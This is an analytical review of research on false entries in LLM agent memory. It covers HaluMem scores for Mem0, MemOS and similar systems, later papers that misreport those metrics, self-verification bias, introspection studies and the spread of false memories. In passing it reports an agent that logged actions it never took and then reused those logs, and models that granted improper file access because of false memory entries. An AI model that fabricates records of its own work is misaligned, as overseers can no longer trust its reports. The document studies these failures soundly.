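### Mem0's result, step by step

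The table gives two quite different scores for the entries Mem0 saved on the Medium version. All 16,291 entries averaged 60.86%, but the 10,556 that corresponded to annotated points averaged 86.26%. Multiplying each count by its average gives the total marks:

$$16{,}291 \times 0.6086 \approx 9{,}915 \qquad 10{,}556 \times 0.8626 \approx 9{,}106$$

The other 5,735 entries therefore earned only about 809 marks between them:

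$$\frac{9{,}915 - 9{,}106}{16{,}291 - 10{,}556} = \frac{809}{5{,}735} \approx 14\%$$

The same calculation gives about 15% for Mem0-Graph, 14% for MemOS, 11% for Supermemory and 4% for Memobase. So a large group of entries in every system received hardly any marks.

The 14% average doesn't show how many of these entries had no support at all. The judge gives two points for a fully supported entry, one for a partly supported entry and none for an unsupported entry, which presumably become marks of 1, 0.5 and 0. If all 809 marks went to fully supported entries, 86% of the 5,735 entries were unsupported. If they all went to partly supported entries, 72% were unsupported.

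By the same reasoning, the judge marked between 25% and 39% of all Mem0's entries as entirely unsupported, and between 39% and 53% as at least partly unsupported. The ranges are wide because Chen and colleagues published averages, not the number of entries that received each mark. Both ranges depend on the assumption that every entry counts equally in the published averages.

### What the judge accepts as support

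If the judge rejected every entry that the annotators had not listed, a score of 14% would be a poor measure of fabrication. For example, Martin might mention a favourite café in passing, and a system could record it correctly even though no memory point covers it.

Missing annotations can't explain the gap, provided that GPT-4o, the judge, followed the instructions that Chen and colleagues print in their appendix. The judge receives the dialogue, the annotated memory points and one entry. It splits the entry into separate facts and treats each fact as supported if either the dialogue or an annotated point states or implies it. The café entry should therefore receive full marks.

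According to the instructions, target precision is also more lenient than its name suggests. An entry belongs to the target group if every fact in it falls under a "field" that the annotations cover, such as employer or food preference, even if the values don't match. If the annotations for a session cover Martin's job and his mental health, the invented entry "Martin has severe depression" would be in the target group. "Martin's sister has severe depression" would probably be outside it, because the annotations have no field for a sister.

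Invented details often introduce a new subject, so this rule tends to move them out of the target group, which explains part of the difference between 86% and 14%. The 60.86% figure covers both groups, so it is a better measure of how far to trust a random entry in Mem0's store.

Two features of the judging make even that figure uncertain. The first is that the judge probably sees only the current session, since the evaluation runs session by session and the instructions describe the annotated points as belonging to "this dialogue". This could make the systems look worse than they were, because an entry can be supported by something the user said months earlier. If Martin named his employer in his first session and a system repeated the name in an entry from his tenth, the judge would find no evidence for it.

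This may explain Memobase's result. If the 4% were accurate, Memobase would have invented nearly everything it wrote outside the annotated subjects, which is hard to believe of a working product. Memobase builds a profile of each user from preferences and past interactions, and Chen and colleagues read its entries directly from its database. Some of those entries may have contained correct information from earlier sessions. Scores for each session would help test this, because Memobase has no earlier information to carry over in a user's first session but a great deal by the fiftieth.

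The second feature could make the systems look better. The instructions treat the whole dialogue as evidence, without separating the user's statements from the assistant's. When the assistant claims to remember that Mark was supportive, the judge could accept "Mark supported the user" as a fact because the dialogue contains that claim. Such an entry might lower a system's false memory resistance without lowering its accuracy.

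It is unclear which effect is larger. In their audit, Liu and Zhao found that 17–21% of sampled entries were unsupported. That is lower than Mem0's range here, but they used a different procedure.

### The trade-off between recall and resistance to distractors

MemOS captured the most annotated facts, with a recall of 74.07% on the Medium version, but ignored only 44.94% of the distractors. Memobase ignored 80.78% of them but captured only 14.55% of the facts. A system that saved nothing would ignore every distractor, so the 87.65% that Mem0 ignored on the Long version doesn't show that it extracts memories well.

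Measured by recall and by the share of distractors it ignored, Mem0 was no more likely to save something true about the user than something the assistant had made up. Its recall was 42.91%, and it ignored 56.80% of the distractors, which means it saved 43.20% of them. An extractor that saved a random 43% of all the details it read, whether or not the user confirmed them, would score about the same.

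Supermemory and Memobase did slightly worse than random selection. Supermemory saved 41.53% of the facts and 48.23% of the distractors, and Memobase saved 14.55% and 19.22%. Only MemOS saved a clearly larger share of the facts (74.07%) than of the distractors (55.06%). On the Long version, its gap narrowed, with 81.90% of the facts and 71.15% of the distractors saved, and every other system saved a larger share of the distractors than of the facts.

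This comparison is probably too harsh. Recall counts only memory points that a system captured completely, and it is unclear from the printed instructions how the judge treats a distractor captured in part. If the judge treats partial captures as failures to ignore the distractor, the distractor figures include partial captures while the recall figures exclude them. Chen and colleagues also report a weighted recall, which gives half credit for partial captures and more weight to important facts, and Mem0 scores 65.03% on it. Mem0 may therefore be better at telling memory points from distractors than the simple comparison suggests, but there is little sign that any of these systems reliably checked who had said something.

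The distractors are also deliberately difficult. The assistant presents each false detail as something it remembers about the user, and the user doesn't object, so a person taking notes might write it down too. The sessions average almost two distractors each, and the study gives no evidence that real assistants misremember that often. The resistance scores measure how a system responds to the assistant's false claims, and a deployed system would store fewer of these errors if its assistant made fewer false claims.

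### How far the results apply to real products

Real conversations differ from the synthetic ones in ways that could affect the error rate. In the published sample, Martin opens a session by stating his job title, his employer and the job's effect on his mental health. Few people talk to a chatbot like this. Ordinary users' hints and half-finished thoughts should be harder to extract correctly than explicit statements, so real entries could contain more errors. However, the synthetic sessions contain about eleven memory points each, while many real requests concern a spreadsheet or a recipe and reveal little about the user. The Long version includes such material, but its inserted questions may be easier to recognise as irrelevant than Nadia's request for a gluten-free soup, because they are so unrelated to the user's life.

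In the study, GPT-4o checked and refined the user profiles, judged the entries, and answered the questions using the stored memories. Using one judge for every system makes the comparison fairer, but the absolute scores could still be wrong. If the judge is too strict about paraphrases, for example, all the systems lose marks for supported entries. Human annotators checked the memory points and questions, but Chen and colleagues report no similar check of the judge's marks.

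The results also apply to the products as they were in 2025. Mem0 replaced its extraction design in April 2026, so we can infer little about the current version from its scores.

MemTensor's interest in its own product, MemOS, is most visible in how the project ranks the systems. The leaderboard by Chen and colleagues gives priority to three scores: accuracy in answering questions, accuracy in updating entries, and an F1 score for extraction. MemOS leads on all three for the Medium version. The F1 score combines recall with target precision:

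$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Recall} \times \text{Target precision}}{\text{Recall} + \text{Target precision}}$$

The F1 score doesn't count distractors or poorly supported entries outside the target group, so MemOS can have the best F1 score, 79.70%, while storing the most distractors. On the project's summary page, Chen and colleagues report answer accuracy below 56% for all systems, which is true of every system except MemOS, at 67.23%. They apparently added MemOS, the company's own product, after testing the others. However, they published its poor resistance scores, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the test.

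### Later tests with the same benchmark

Several groups have since run new systems on HaluMem and reported much higher scores, but some of the apparent progress comes from a change in terminology. Yang and colleagues report a "memory accuracy" of 94.68% for ProMem, a system that checks entries before saving them. They list Mem0's memory accuracy as 86.26%, but in the original HaluMem results that figure is Mem0's target precision, and its memory accuracy is 60.86%. ProMem's score is presumably target precision too, so its improvement over Mem0 is about 8 percentage points, not 34.

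The table also lists MemOS's weighted recall (84.81%) in a column that gives Mem0's ordinary recall (42.91%). This error makes ProMem's recall of 81.37% look lower than MemOS's, although MemOS's ordinary recall was 74.07%.

*NLPG* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, repeats the 86.26% figure but calls it "Memory Accuracy". It also compares scores from different data. Its own system answered 164 questions about users held out of training, while the Mem0 scores beside it match those Chen and colleagues obtained from all 20 users.

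Other teams emphasise the F1 score. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, MOSAIC, had F1 scores of 86.77% on the Medium version and 85.84% on the Long version. This stability over long histories is encouraging, since Mem0's F1 score fell from 57.31% on Medium to 6.22% on Long. But F1 can't show whether MOSAIC wrote many unsupported entries outside the annotated subjects.

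*TRUSTMEM* reports an F1 score of 69.45% and a recall of 56.73%. It describes the F1 score as a 12.14-point improvement on the strongest earlier result, from Mem0, but leaves out MemOS, whose published F1 score is about ten points higher than TRUSTMEM's. In the paper's tests, a competing system called AtomMem had the highest accuracy but missed most of the useful facts, which is another example of the trade-off between accuracy and completeness.

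MemTensor's own *MemReader* reports the highest accuracy in these later tests. The larger of its two extraction models can save an entry, search older memories to resolve an unclear reference, hold back incomplete information, or ignore a message. On HaluMem-Medium, the models scored between 91.31% and 95.66% for memory accuracy and between 88.40% and 96.57% for recall. Memory accuracy appears to have its original meaning here, because the column shows 60.86% for Mem0, and the improvement over that figure would be substantial.

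Some of the difference could come from a more generous judge. GPT-4.1-mini judged the MemReader models, but the rows for the older systems are identical to the original results, which GPT-4o judged.

The three MemReader models also did poorly at resisting distractors, scoring 33.84%, 18.24% and 19.18%, compared with 44.94% for MemOS. The table marks lower scores as better, although higher scores are better under the original definition. If the developers used the original formula, their best extractor, which scored 19.18%, stored about 81% of the false details that the assistant introduced.

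A system can have high accuracy and low resistance because distractors may make up only a small part of what it saves. But the judge also accepts the assistant's statements as evidence, which probably raises accuracy scores. A model could learn to record the dialogue faithfully, including the assistant's errors, and score well for it.

Other researchers could have missed this weakness because not all of them measure it. Ha and colleagues, for example, use the benchmark's scores for recall, target precision, accuracy and F1 but leave out resistance to distractors. The later tests give good reason to think that extractors now miss fewer facts. The evidence that they store fewer false entries is weaker, and for claims that come from the assistant, it suggests they store more.

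### Why scores for final answers cannot locate the fault

Most tests of agent memory score the answers to questions posed at the end. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), a study of 12 systems, criticises earlier benchmarks for treating a memory system as a black box, and separates extraction from storage, retrieval and maintenance.

The rate of hallucinated answers can be a misleading measure of how easily false claims get into a system's memory. On the Medium version of HaluMem, MemOS stored the most distractors but gave the fewest hallucinated answers (15.17%), while Memobase stored the fewest distractors and gave the most hallucinated answers (29.97%). A likelier explanation for Memobase's rate than an easily misled extractor is that it had saved so few facts that GPT-4o often had to answer without the relevant one.

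An almost empty store can improve some scores. Some questions are about details the user never mentioned, and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. Mem0 answered 85.02% of these correctly on the Medium version and 86.35% on the Long version, where it had captured only 3.23% of the facts. Its accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 40.18% on Medium to 7.76% on Long.

In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) directly measured the disagreement between memory stores and answers. They wrote 30 sequences of changing facts, most of them about technical work, and had language models write emails, meeting notes and other documents that revealed each change. After every document, they compared the memory store with the facts it should have held. They also asked questions in the usual way.

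The two scores differed by 16 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points in 44% of the sequences. Sometimes the store was wrong but the answer was right, because the answering model worked out the current fact from fragments. In other cases the store was right, but the system failed to retrieve the relevant entry. The system correctly decided whether to create, update, reinforce or replace a fact only 20% of the time, but this was not apparent from its answers.

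The 16-point average comes from a single system and would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Toma and colleagues designed two of their six categories to make the scores disagree. They also claim that no earlier benchmark inspects the memory store, but HaluMem does. A more serious limitation for studying false entries is that their main score for the store measures only the share of expected facts it contains. A store with every expected fact and a hundred invented ones would receive full marks, so a test also needs to count the invented entries.

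*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports a precision of 89.08% for Mem0, compared with 60.86% in HaluMem, but the higher figure measures answers rather than stored entries. The system retrieved entries in response to a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised them into an answer. A false entry would lower the precision only if the system retrieved it and the model used it, so most of Mem0's 5,735 poorly supported entries could remain in the store without affecting such a score.

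A control condition can help researchers locate the cause of wrong answers without inspecting every entry. *Route to Remember* (2026) includes one in which the answering model receives HaluMem's annotated memory points instead of the entries a system extracted. If the model still answers a question wrongly, extraction is not the cause. If it answers correctly only in this condition, the fault is in the memory system, though it could be in extraction, updating or retrieval.

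## Can an agent tell a true memory from a fabricated one?

An agent's database retrieves entries close in meaning to the current question without testing whether they are true, and a false entry can be as close as a true one. MemoryPlugin's *How Memory Systems Break in Production* relays a developer's account of an agent that logged three actions it had never taken and then used those logs as context in its next session. MemoryPlugin says such an entry "passes every retrieval check".

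The model that reads a stored memory might notice that it is wrong, but its ability to check depends on whether it can still read the conversation. If it has only the stored sentence, it is limited because it can't compare that sentence with what was said. One argument holds that the agent can't tell faithful records from invented ones because the same model weights (the numbers that training fixes) produce both, but shared weights don't cause this limit. Access to the conversation removes the limit, though shared weights may then matter because a model can repeat its own mistake when it checks its work.

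### When the agent has only the stored sentence

Suppose one user writes, "I'm allergic to penicillin." Another writes that her father is allergic to penicillin and asks which antibiotics he can take. The extractor saves the same sentence for both of them: "The user is allergic to penicillin." Months later, both users ask the agent the same question $q$, and the system puts the question and the entry $e$ into the prompt. A language model calculates the probability of each possible answer $y$ from its prompt alone. If $c_1$ is the conversation that supports the entry and $c_2$ is the one about the father, then:

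$$P(y \mid q, e, c_1) = P(y \mid q, e) = P(y \mid q, e, c_2)$$

The two users may get different answers by chance, because the model samples its words, but it can't systematically give the daughter more careful answers. Identical prompts also produce identical activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, so a tool that inspected them at this stage would find no difference either.

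This argument does not depend on who wrote the entry or which model reads it. A larger model, or one from another company, would receive the same two prompts. Only the conversation distinguishes the two users, and the agent no longer has it.

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested a related limit by planting errors in simple tasks. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2. The model accepts a false statement that the pens come to \$27, so it calculates a total of \$55 instead of \$46. A later session receives a short note about the task and a message that the cost of the pens was wrong. The model can recalculate if the note lists the items, but no model can if the note gives only the \$55 total. Kwon found the same pattern on a benchmark of agents that use software tools. Models ranging from 3 billion parameters to the most advanced available chose the correct action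 at most 14% of the time when the notes had lost their source, compared with 60–100% when the notes kept it.

Without the source, four of the eight models confidently gave the wrong value, while the others declined to answer. But when Kwon required an answer in a fixed field with no option to decline, the models that had declined gave the inherited wrong value 72–100% of the time. Their caution was useful, but it didn't come from knowing which value was right. The study is a single-author preprint that tested planted arithmetic errors, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary memory entries.

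### The clues that remain

Real prompts usually differ in other ways too, and those differences can help. If the daughter's store also contains "The user took amoxicillin for a chest infection in March", a model could notice a conflict, since amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. But the same extractor produced these other entries, and many entries have nothing nearby to confirm or contradict them.

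Without such evidence, the model can only consider how often similar entries are correct. Suppose 80 users in a large group report a penicillin allergy and the extractor records it for all 80, but also for 20 users who only discussed a relative's allergy. Of the 100 identical entries, 80 are supported, so the best estimate for each is 80%. If only 5 users had reported the allergy and the extractor still made 20 false entries, the estimate would fall to 20%. The agent doesn't know these numbers, and even if it did, it would have to give every such entry the same estimate.

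Checking plausibility can help an agent catch absurd entries. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an agent with a text memory that received distorted versions of its past conversations. In one run, 40% of the text was random. The agent saved none of the inserted passages from *Moby-Dick* and wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted. When the distortion instead replaced details with plausible but wrong ones, the agent stored them as facts and later used them in its answers. Extractors tend to fill gaps with typical details, so most false entries probably resemble these plausible errors more than the *Moby-Dick* passages.

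The wording of an entry can also influence the agent that reads it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models grant or refuse access to files. A memory entry described an employee named Alice as an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files. When the entry presented this as fact, every model granted 81% of her requests, apparently all those an administrator could make. Attributing the claim to a user clearly lowered the rate for only one model, and attributing it to an official "system of record" made no difference. When the entry described Alice as "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%.

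Hedged wording would therefore be a useful clue if extractors preserved it. But in four test conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion in passing and never corrected it, both Mem0 and another product, LangMem, stored the promotion as an unqualified fact, so the reader responds to confidence that the extractor added.

General distrust of the memory doesn't solve the problem. When Kwon told the models not to rely on it, they stopped granting improper requests, but they also passed every request to a human when the memory was correct. With a staff directory to check as a second source, all three models in that test made the right decision every time. The directory was always accurate, which made the comparison easy, but the result fits the argument above. A true entry and a false one now produced different prompts, because the directory matched one and contradicted the other.

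### When the conversation is still available

If the agent can open the conversation and reads it carefully, it can tell which of the two penicillin entries is supported, because one transcript mentions the user's own allergy and the other mentions her father's.

A model that checks a memory it wrote can repeat its original error, because it uses the same weights for both tasks. Nadia wrote that her sister and her flatmate came to dinner and that "she" had coeliac disease. If a model tends to link such pronouns to the family member, it would record that Nadia's sister has the disease, and the same tendency would make the entry look correct when the model later checked it against the message. Because the writing and checking errors would be correlated, the check would catch fewer errors than its general accuracy suggests.

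Testing for this effect is hard because some errors are difficult for every model to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to advanced mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two explanations. They had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model wrote them. Their statistical model accounted for some judges accepting more answers in general and some models' errors being more convincing to every judge. Even so, all six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios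 between 2.32 and 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A bias toward familiar answers was probably not the reason. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the same model to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. When a model repeatedly checked its own answers and revised them based on its verdicts, it corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers over five rounds.

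Many memory checks should be easier than interpreting a medical image, because they only require finding a statement in a conversation. To test an invented job title, a checker only has to look for any mention of a job, and it should be able to tell that there is none even if it tends to guess typical jobs. Shared weights are more likely to matter for errors of interpretation, such as Nadia's "she", where the checker has to interpret the same words as the writer.

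Text-based tasks show a similar pattern. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. They measured the benefit of a checker as follows:

$$\text{Verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of those the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Gains also shrank as the answers the two models tended to give became more similar.

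Correlated error is only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models. A second check has fewer errors left to find when a model has already checked its work while writing, so it would have more to find in entries that an extractor wrote without any reasoning.

Evidence that a different model should do the checking is weaker than these results suggest. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces, according to Song's logs. Reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly better overall than reviews by the original model in a new session, but they found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either model found, both found 41%,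 compared with 52% for two reviews by the original model. One review from each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it was a different model.

Planted errors are also a poor test of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, since they don't come from the model's tendencies. The records of the original model's reviews contain no raw output, and Song could not verify them. Changing models does not make errors independent. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which pairs of models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

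### Signals inside the model

Using the same weights to report and to invent doesn't rule out an internal trace of which one a model is doing. The weights are fixed, but the activations change with every prompt, and copying "penicillin" from a message may produce different activations from adding it as a guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether the activations differ and whether anyone can read the difference.

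Repeated sampling gives a signal without opening the model. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, uses disagreement between samples as a sign of unreliability. One generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten extractions from Nadia's message name her sister five times and her flatmate five times, $H$ is 1 bit, which reveals that the name is a guess. If all ten name her sister, $H$ is 0, even though the message is just as ambiguous. The method detects guesses that vary, but not a consistent tendency to guess the same way. It also has to run on the conversation. A later model that reads "Nadia's sister has coeliac disease" will repeat the claim in every sample.

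A confidence score would take less work, but it helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of entries scored at 80% are supported. In the NeuSymMS example, the extractor gave a score of 0.85 to a home address the user had never stated.

Researchers have also looked for signals in the model's activations. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "supported" or "unsupported" from the activations. Others have identified circuits that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. These circuits could help explain why a model declines to give the biography of an unknown athlete, but they reflect what the model learned in training. Nadia is a private person, so the model learned nothing about her in training, whether or not she mentioned an allergy. A probe for memory extraction would instead need to detect whether the detail came from the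 messages.

In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a probe-like method for detecting "false memory", by which they mean experience that doesn't suit a new setting, such as driving habits from the United States applied in the United Kingdom. Such a memory can be entirely accurate. The method compares a model's activations on familiar and hypothetical questions before the model answers. It scored between 76.2% and 96.7% at separating false memories from faithful ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. This result shows that activations can reveal a poor fit between a memory and a question, but no method of this kind could tell the two penicillin users apart, because their prompts are identical.

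### Recognising words that the model did not choose

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that models can use traces of their own earlier processing. Researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

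A model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and judging "bread" to be an unlikely reply. To test whether the model was doing more than this, the researchers inserted a pattern of activations representing "bread" into its processing of the text before the reply. The model then tended to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Inserting the same pattern later, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on activations from before the reply, which normally reflect what it was about to say.

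The paper calls this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In a related test, the researchers inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, with no false alarms in 100 control trials.

Studies from 2026 suggest that models hold more information than their answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms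 of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identifies a possible cause, which is that injected concepts have to overcome late-layer features that favour the answer "No". It also describes the experimental setting as highly artificial.

Researchers still dispute what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether models represent their own states at all or merely react to an irregularity and report it. It cites Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models notice that something is odd but often guess what it is. If models react only to irregularity, the signal would be weakest for the ordinary, plausible fabrications that extractors tend to produce.

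Tests that replace a longer part of the model's reply have a similar problem, because the text itself can reveal the change. The instructions in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tell the model that researchers may have written the beginning of its answer and ask it to look for an abrupt change of style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also reject inserted text because it objects to the content, without recognising that someone else wrote it. Neither style nor objectionable content helps much with memory entries, since an extractor writes true and false entries in the same style and most are inoffensive.

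These experiments also test something different from extraction hallucination. The Anthropic test is about whether the model meant to produce a word. An extractor that invents a job title did, in this sense, mean to produce it, so recognising the entry as its own output would not tell the model whether the conversation supported it.

### Why the signal disappears

The signals exist at different times, and most of the useful ones exist only while the extractor is working.

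| Signal | While the extractor writes the entry | When a later model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the conversation | Available | Available only if the agent can still open the conversation |
| Disagreement between repeated extractions | Available for the cost of extra model calls | Lost |
| The extractor's confidence | Available, but often poorly calibrated | Lost unless the system saves it |
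| Activations that reflect the extractor's intended words | Available to whoever runs the model | Lost |
| Features for known and unknown entities | Available, but they concern knowledge from training | Available, with the same limitation |
| Hedged wording | Available if the user hedged | Available only if the extractor kept it |
| Plausibility of the claim | Available | Available |
| Fit between the memory and a new task | Not applicable, because there is no task yet | Available |

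When the extractor's call ends, the system saves a sentence and perhaps a few fields, such as a date, and normally discards the activations. The model that later reads the memory computes new activations from the text in its prompt. Even if it has the same weights as the extractor, it has no access to the earlier activations. Whatever they revealed about a guess can influence the later model only through something the system saved.

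The system has to save the signal and pass it on to the later model, which then has to use it. Mem0's search results at first left out the speaker labels that its store contained. In Kwon's access test, a separate "unverified" tag on the memory had no effect on two of the five models. Writing the doubt into the memory's sentence ("recorded but never verified") reduced improper grants to 1% or less for all five.

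### How people judge where a memory came from

People face a similar problem. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) presents a framework for how people work out where a memory came from, and uses it to discuss eyewitness testimony and how fiction can enter people's beliefs about fact. According to a summary in *Monitoring what is real*, the framework proposes that memories carry no label naming their source, so people infer it from features of the memory, such as place and time, sounds and colours, emotional quality, and traces of the thinking that accompanied it. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded but has no images of it may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

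The same features help people tell real events from imagined ones, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of one's own thoughts typically contain fewer perceptual details and more traces of mental effort than memories of outside events. The method is fallible because a vivid daydream can resemble a memory of a real event.

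The entry "The user is allergic to penicillin" has none of these features. It doesn't include the user's tone, the topic of the conversation, or any trace of the step from the father's allergy to the daughter's. The extractor removes such details to keep the entry short, and it writes observed and inferred facts in the same form. Only the meaning of the sentence remains. People can use meaning too, as in the example from *Source memory for advertisements*, where someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This strategy works only when the world matches expectations. People can combine it with other evidence, but an agent that has only the entry has little other evidence to use.

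A database could link each entry to the messages behind it, which would provide the source label that human memory lacks. The label would be only as accurate as the process that assigned it, and language models can be poor at identifying sources. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test that psychologists use with people. They tested six open models from the Gemma and Llama families on pairs of words. The researchers supplied both words in some pairs, and the model had to produce the second word in others. The models then had to say where each second word had come from.

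Every model identified all of its own words correctly when asked immediately. If the question came after a block of pairs, the models identified 76% of the words the researchers had supplied but only 38% of their own. Random guessing would give 50% for each, so the models tended to say that their own words had been supplied to them. People show a similar bias on word pairs, often mistaking something they imagined for something they perceived. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both scores to about 57%, which did not improve the average.

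The models' confidence predicted accuracy when the question was immediate, but was unrelated to it after the delay. Newer and larger models may do better, since none of the six uses more than 70 billion parameters at a time. But the test was simpler than memory extraction. It involved single words and two possible sources, and the exchange in which each word first appeared seems to have still been in the model's context. An extractor that makes the same mistake would record the assistant's suggestion as something the user said, as in the *HaluMem* example of Mark.

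## What happens after a false entry is stored?

Suppose the extractor turned Nadia's request for a soup recipe into the entry "Nadia follows a gluten-free diet". Three weeks later she asks the agent where to have dinner in Leeds. The entry is close in meaning to her question, so the search ranks it near the top and the system puts it into the prompt. The answering model has no other information about what Nadia eats, so it recommends only restaurants with gluten-free menus. Every step after the extraction worked as intended, and Nadia may never find out that the agent left other restaurants out.

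Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed planted errors along this path in *MemDoctor*. Their system answers questions about long conversations that include photographs. In 133 cases, they replaced a value in the records behind a correct answer with a plausible wrong one, ran the rest of the conversation, and asked the question again. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. An altered record appeared among the top eight search results every time. The answer was wrong in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for the control, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted an altered record as evidence. Across all the kinds of error they planted, 267 answers became wrong, and restoring only the original fact corrected 209 of them.

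A false entry does much less damage when the store also contains the truth. The wrong value raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points over the control when another record or image still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when nothing else did. When a fact is invented, the store will often have nothing to support the right answer because the user never discussed the subject, just as Nadia has never told the agent that she eats bread.

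An empty memory can be safer than a false one. In Kwon's tests, a reader model given model-compressed notes repeated a wrong value in up to 39% of trials. When given no notes, it always declined to answer.

### How one entry becomes several

A false entry can lead to another through re-extraction. For example, the agent might begin its reply to Nadia with "Since you eat gluten-free", and she might thank it and pick a restaurant without disputing the claim. The extractor then reads this exchange and saves "Nadia prefers restaurants with gluten-free menus". The new entry looks better supported than the original false entry because its provenance leads to a real message, but the agent's message only repeated the original.

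The old entry can also reach the extractor directly, even if the assistant never mentioned it. Mem0's current design puts similar memories into the extraction prompt. According to the independent code review, this is meant to help the model avoid duplicates and link related facts. A developer who sends the agent's whole prompt, including recalled entries, to the extractor would create the same risk.

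A good duplicate check would stop the copy. In Mem0's 2025 design, a model could return NOOP if the store already contained the claim. The 2026 design rejects only entries with identical wording, so the sentence about restaurants would pass.

Each copy makes the claim easier to retrieve. If a system retrieves five entries and three of them concern Nadia's supposed diet, only two places remain for anything else. Copies with different wording also match different questions. For a question $q$ and copies $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the claim's best match is

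$$s(q) = \max_i \cos(q, e_i)$$

where $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. Another copy can raise this value but never lower it. The first entry matches questions about meals, and a later one about rice flour would match questions about baking. The answering model may also take several agreeing entries as confirmation, though all of them come from one soup recipe.

### A controlled test of the loop

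In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much these copies matter. For each of 190 questions from existing benchmarks, they took a wrong answer from another question and created three versions of the history. In the first, they stored the wrong answer once. In the second, they also searched for it six times without writing anything. In the third, they wrote a new entry derived from it after each of the six searches. They then added the same verified correction to all three and ran 30 more searches without writing.

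Their main measure, Echo Density, is the share of the search results that the old claim occupies:

$$\text{Echo Density} = \frac{\sum_{r \in F} s_r / \log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 1 / \log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $r$ is an entry's rank among $N$ results, $F$ is the set of ranks of entries derived from the old claim, and $s_r$ is an entry's similarity to that claim. The weight $1/\log_2(r+1)$ makes entries nearer the top count more. With four results, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, which sum to 2.56. One exact copy in first place therefore scores 1/2.56, or 0.39, and exact copies in all four places score 1.

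The table shows the range across four memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem), with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers.

| Measure | No copies written, with or without extra searches | Six copies written |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Final answers that repeated the old claim | 0% | 19.5–23.2% |
| Correct final answers | 98.4% | 64.2–68.4% |

Searching alone changed nothing, so the damage came from writing entries to the store. The damage lasted even after the correction, as Echo Density stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 through all 30 searches with no sign of decline. If Nadia told her agent that she eats bread, she would add one true entry to a store that might already contain seven false ones.

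The researchers planted the wrong answers and wrote the copies on a schedule, so the test shows the effect of the copies but not how often they arise. The test covered four systems, but three of them (A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem) had identical scores, to three decimal places, at each of the 30 searches. It probably measured the same retrieval process three times, so the results provide less independent confirmation than four different systems would.

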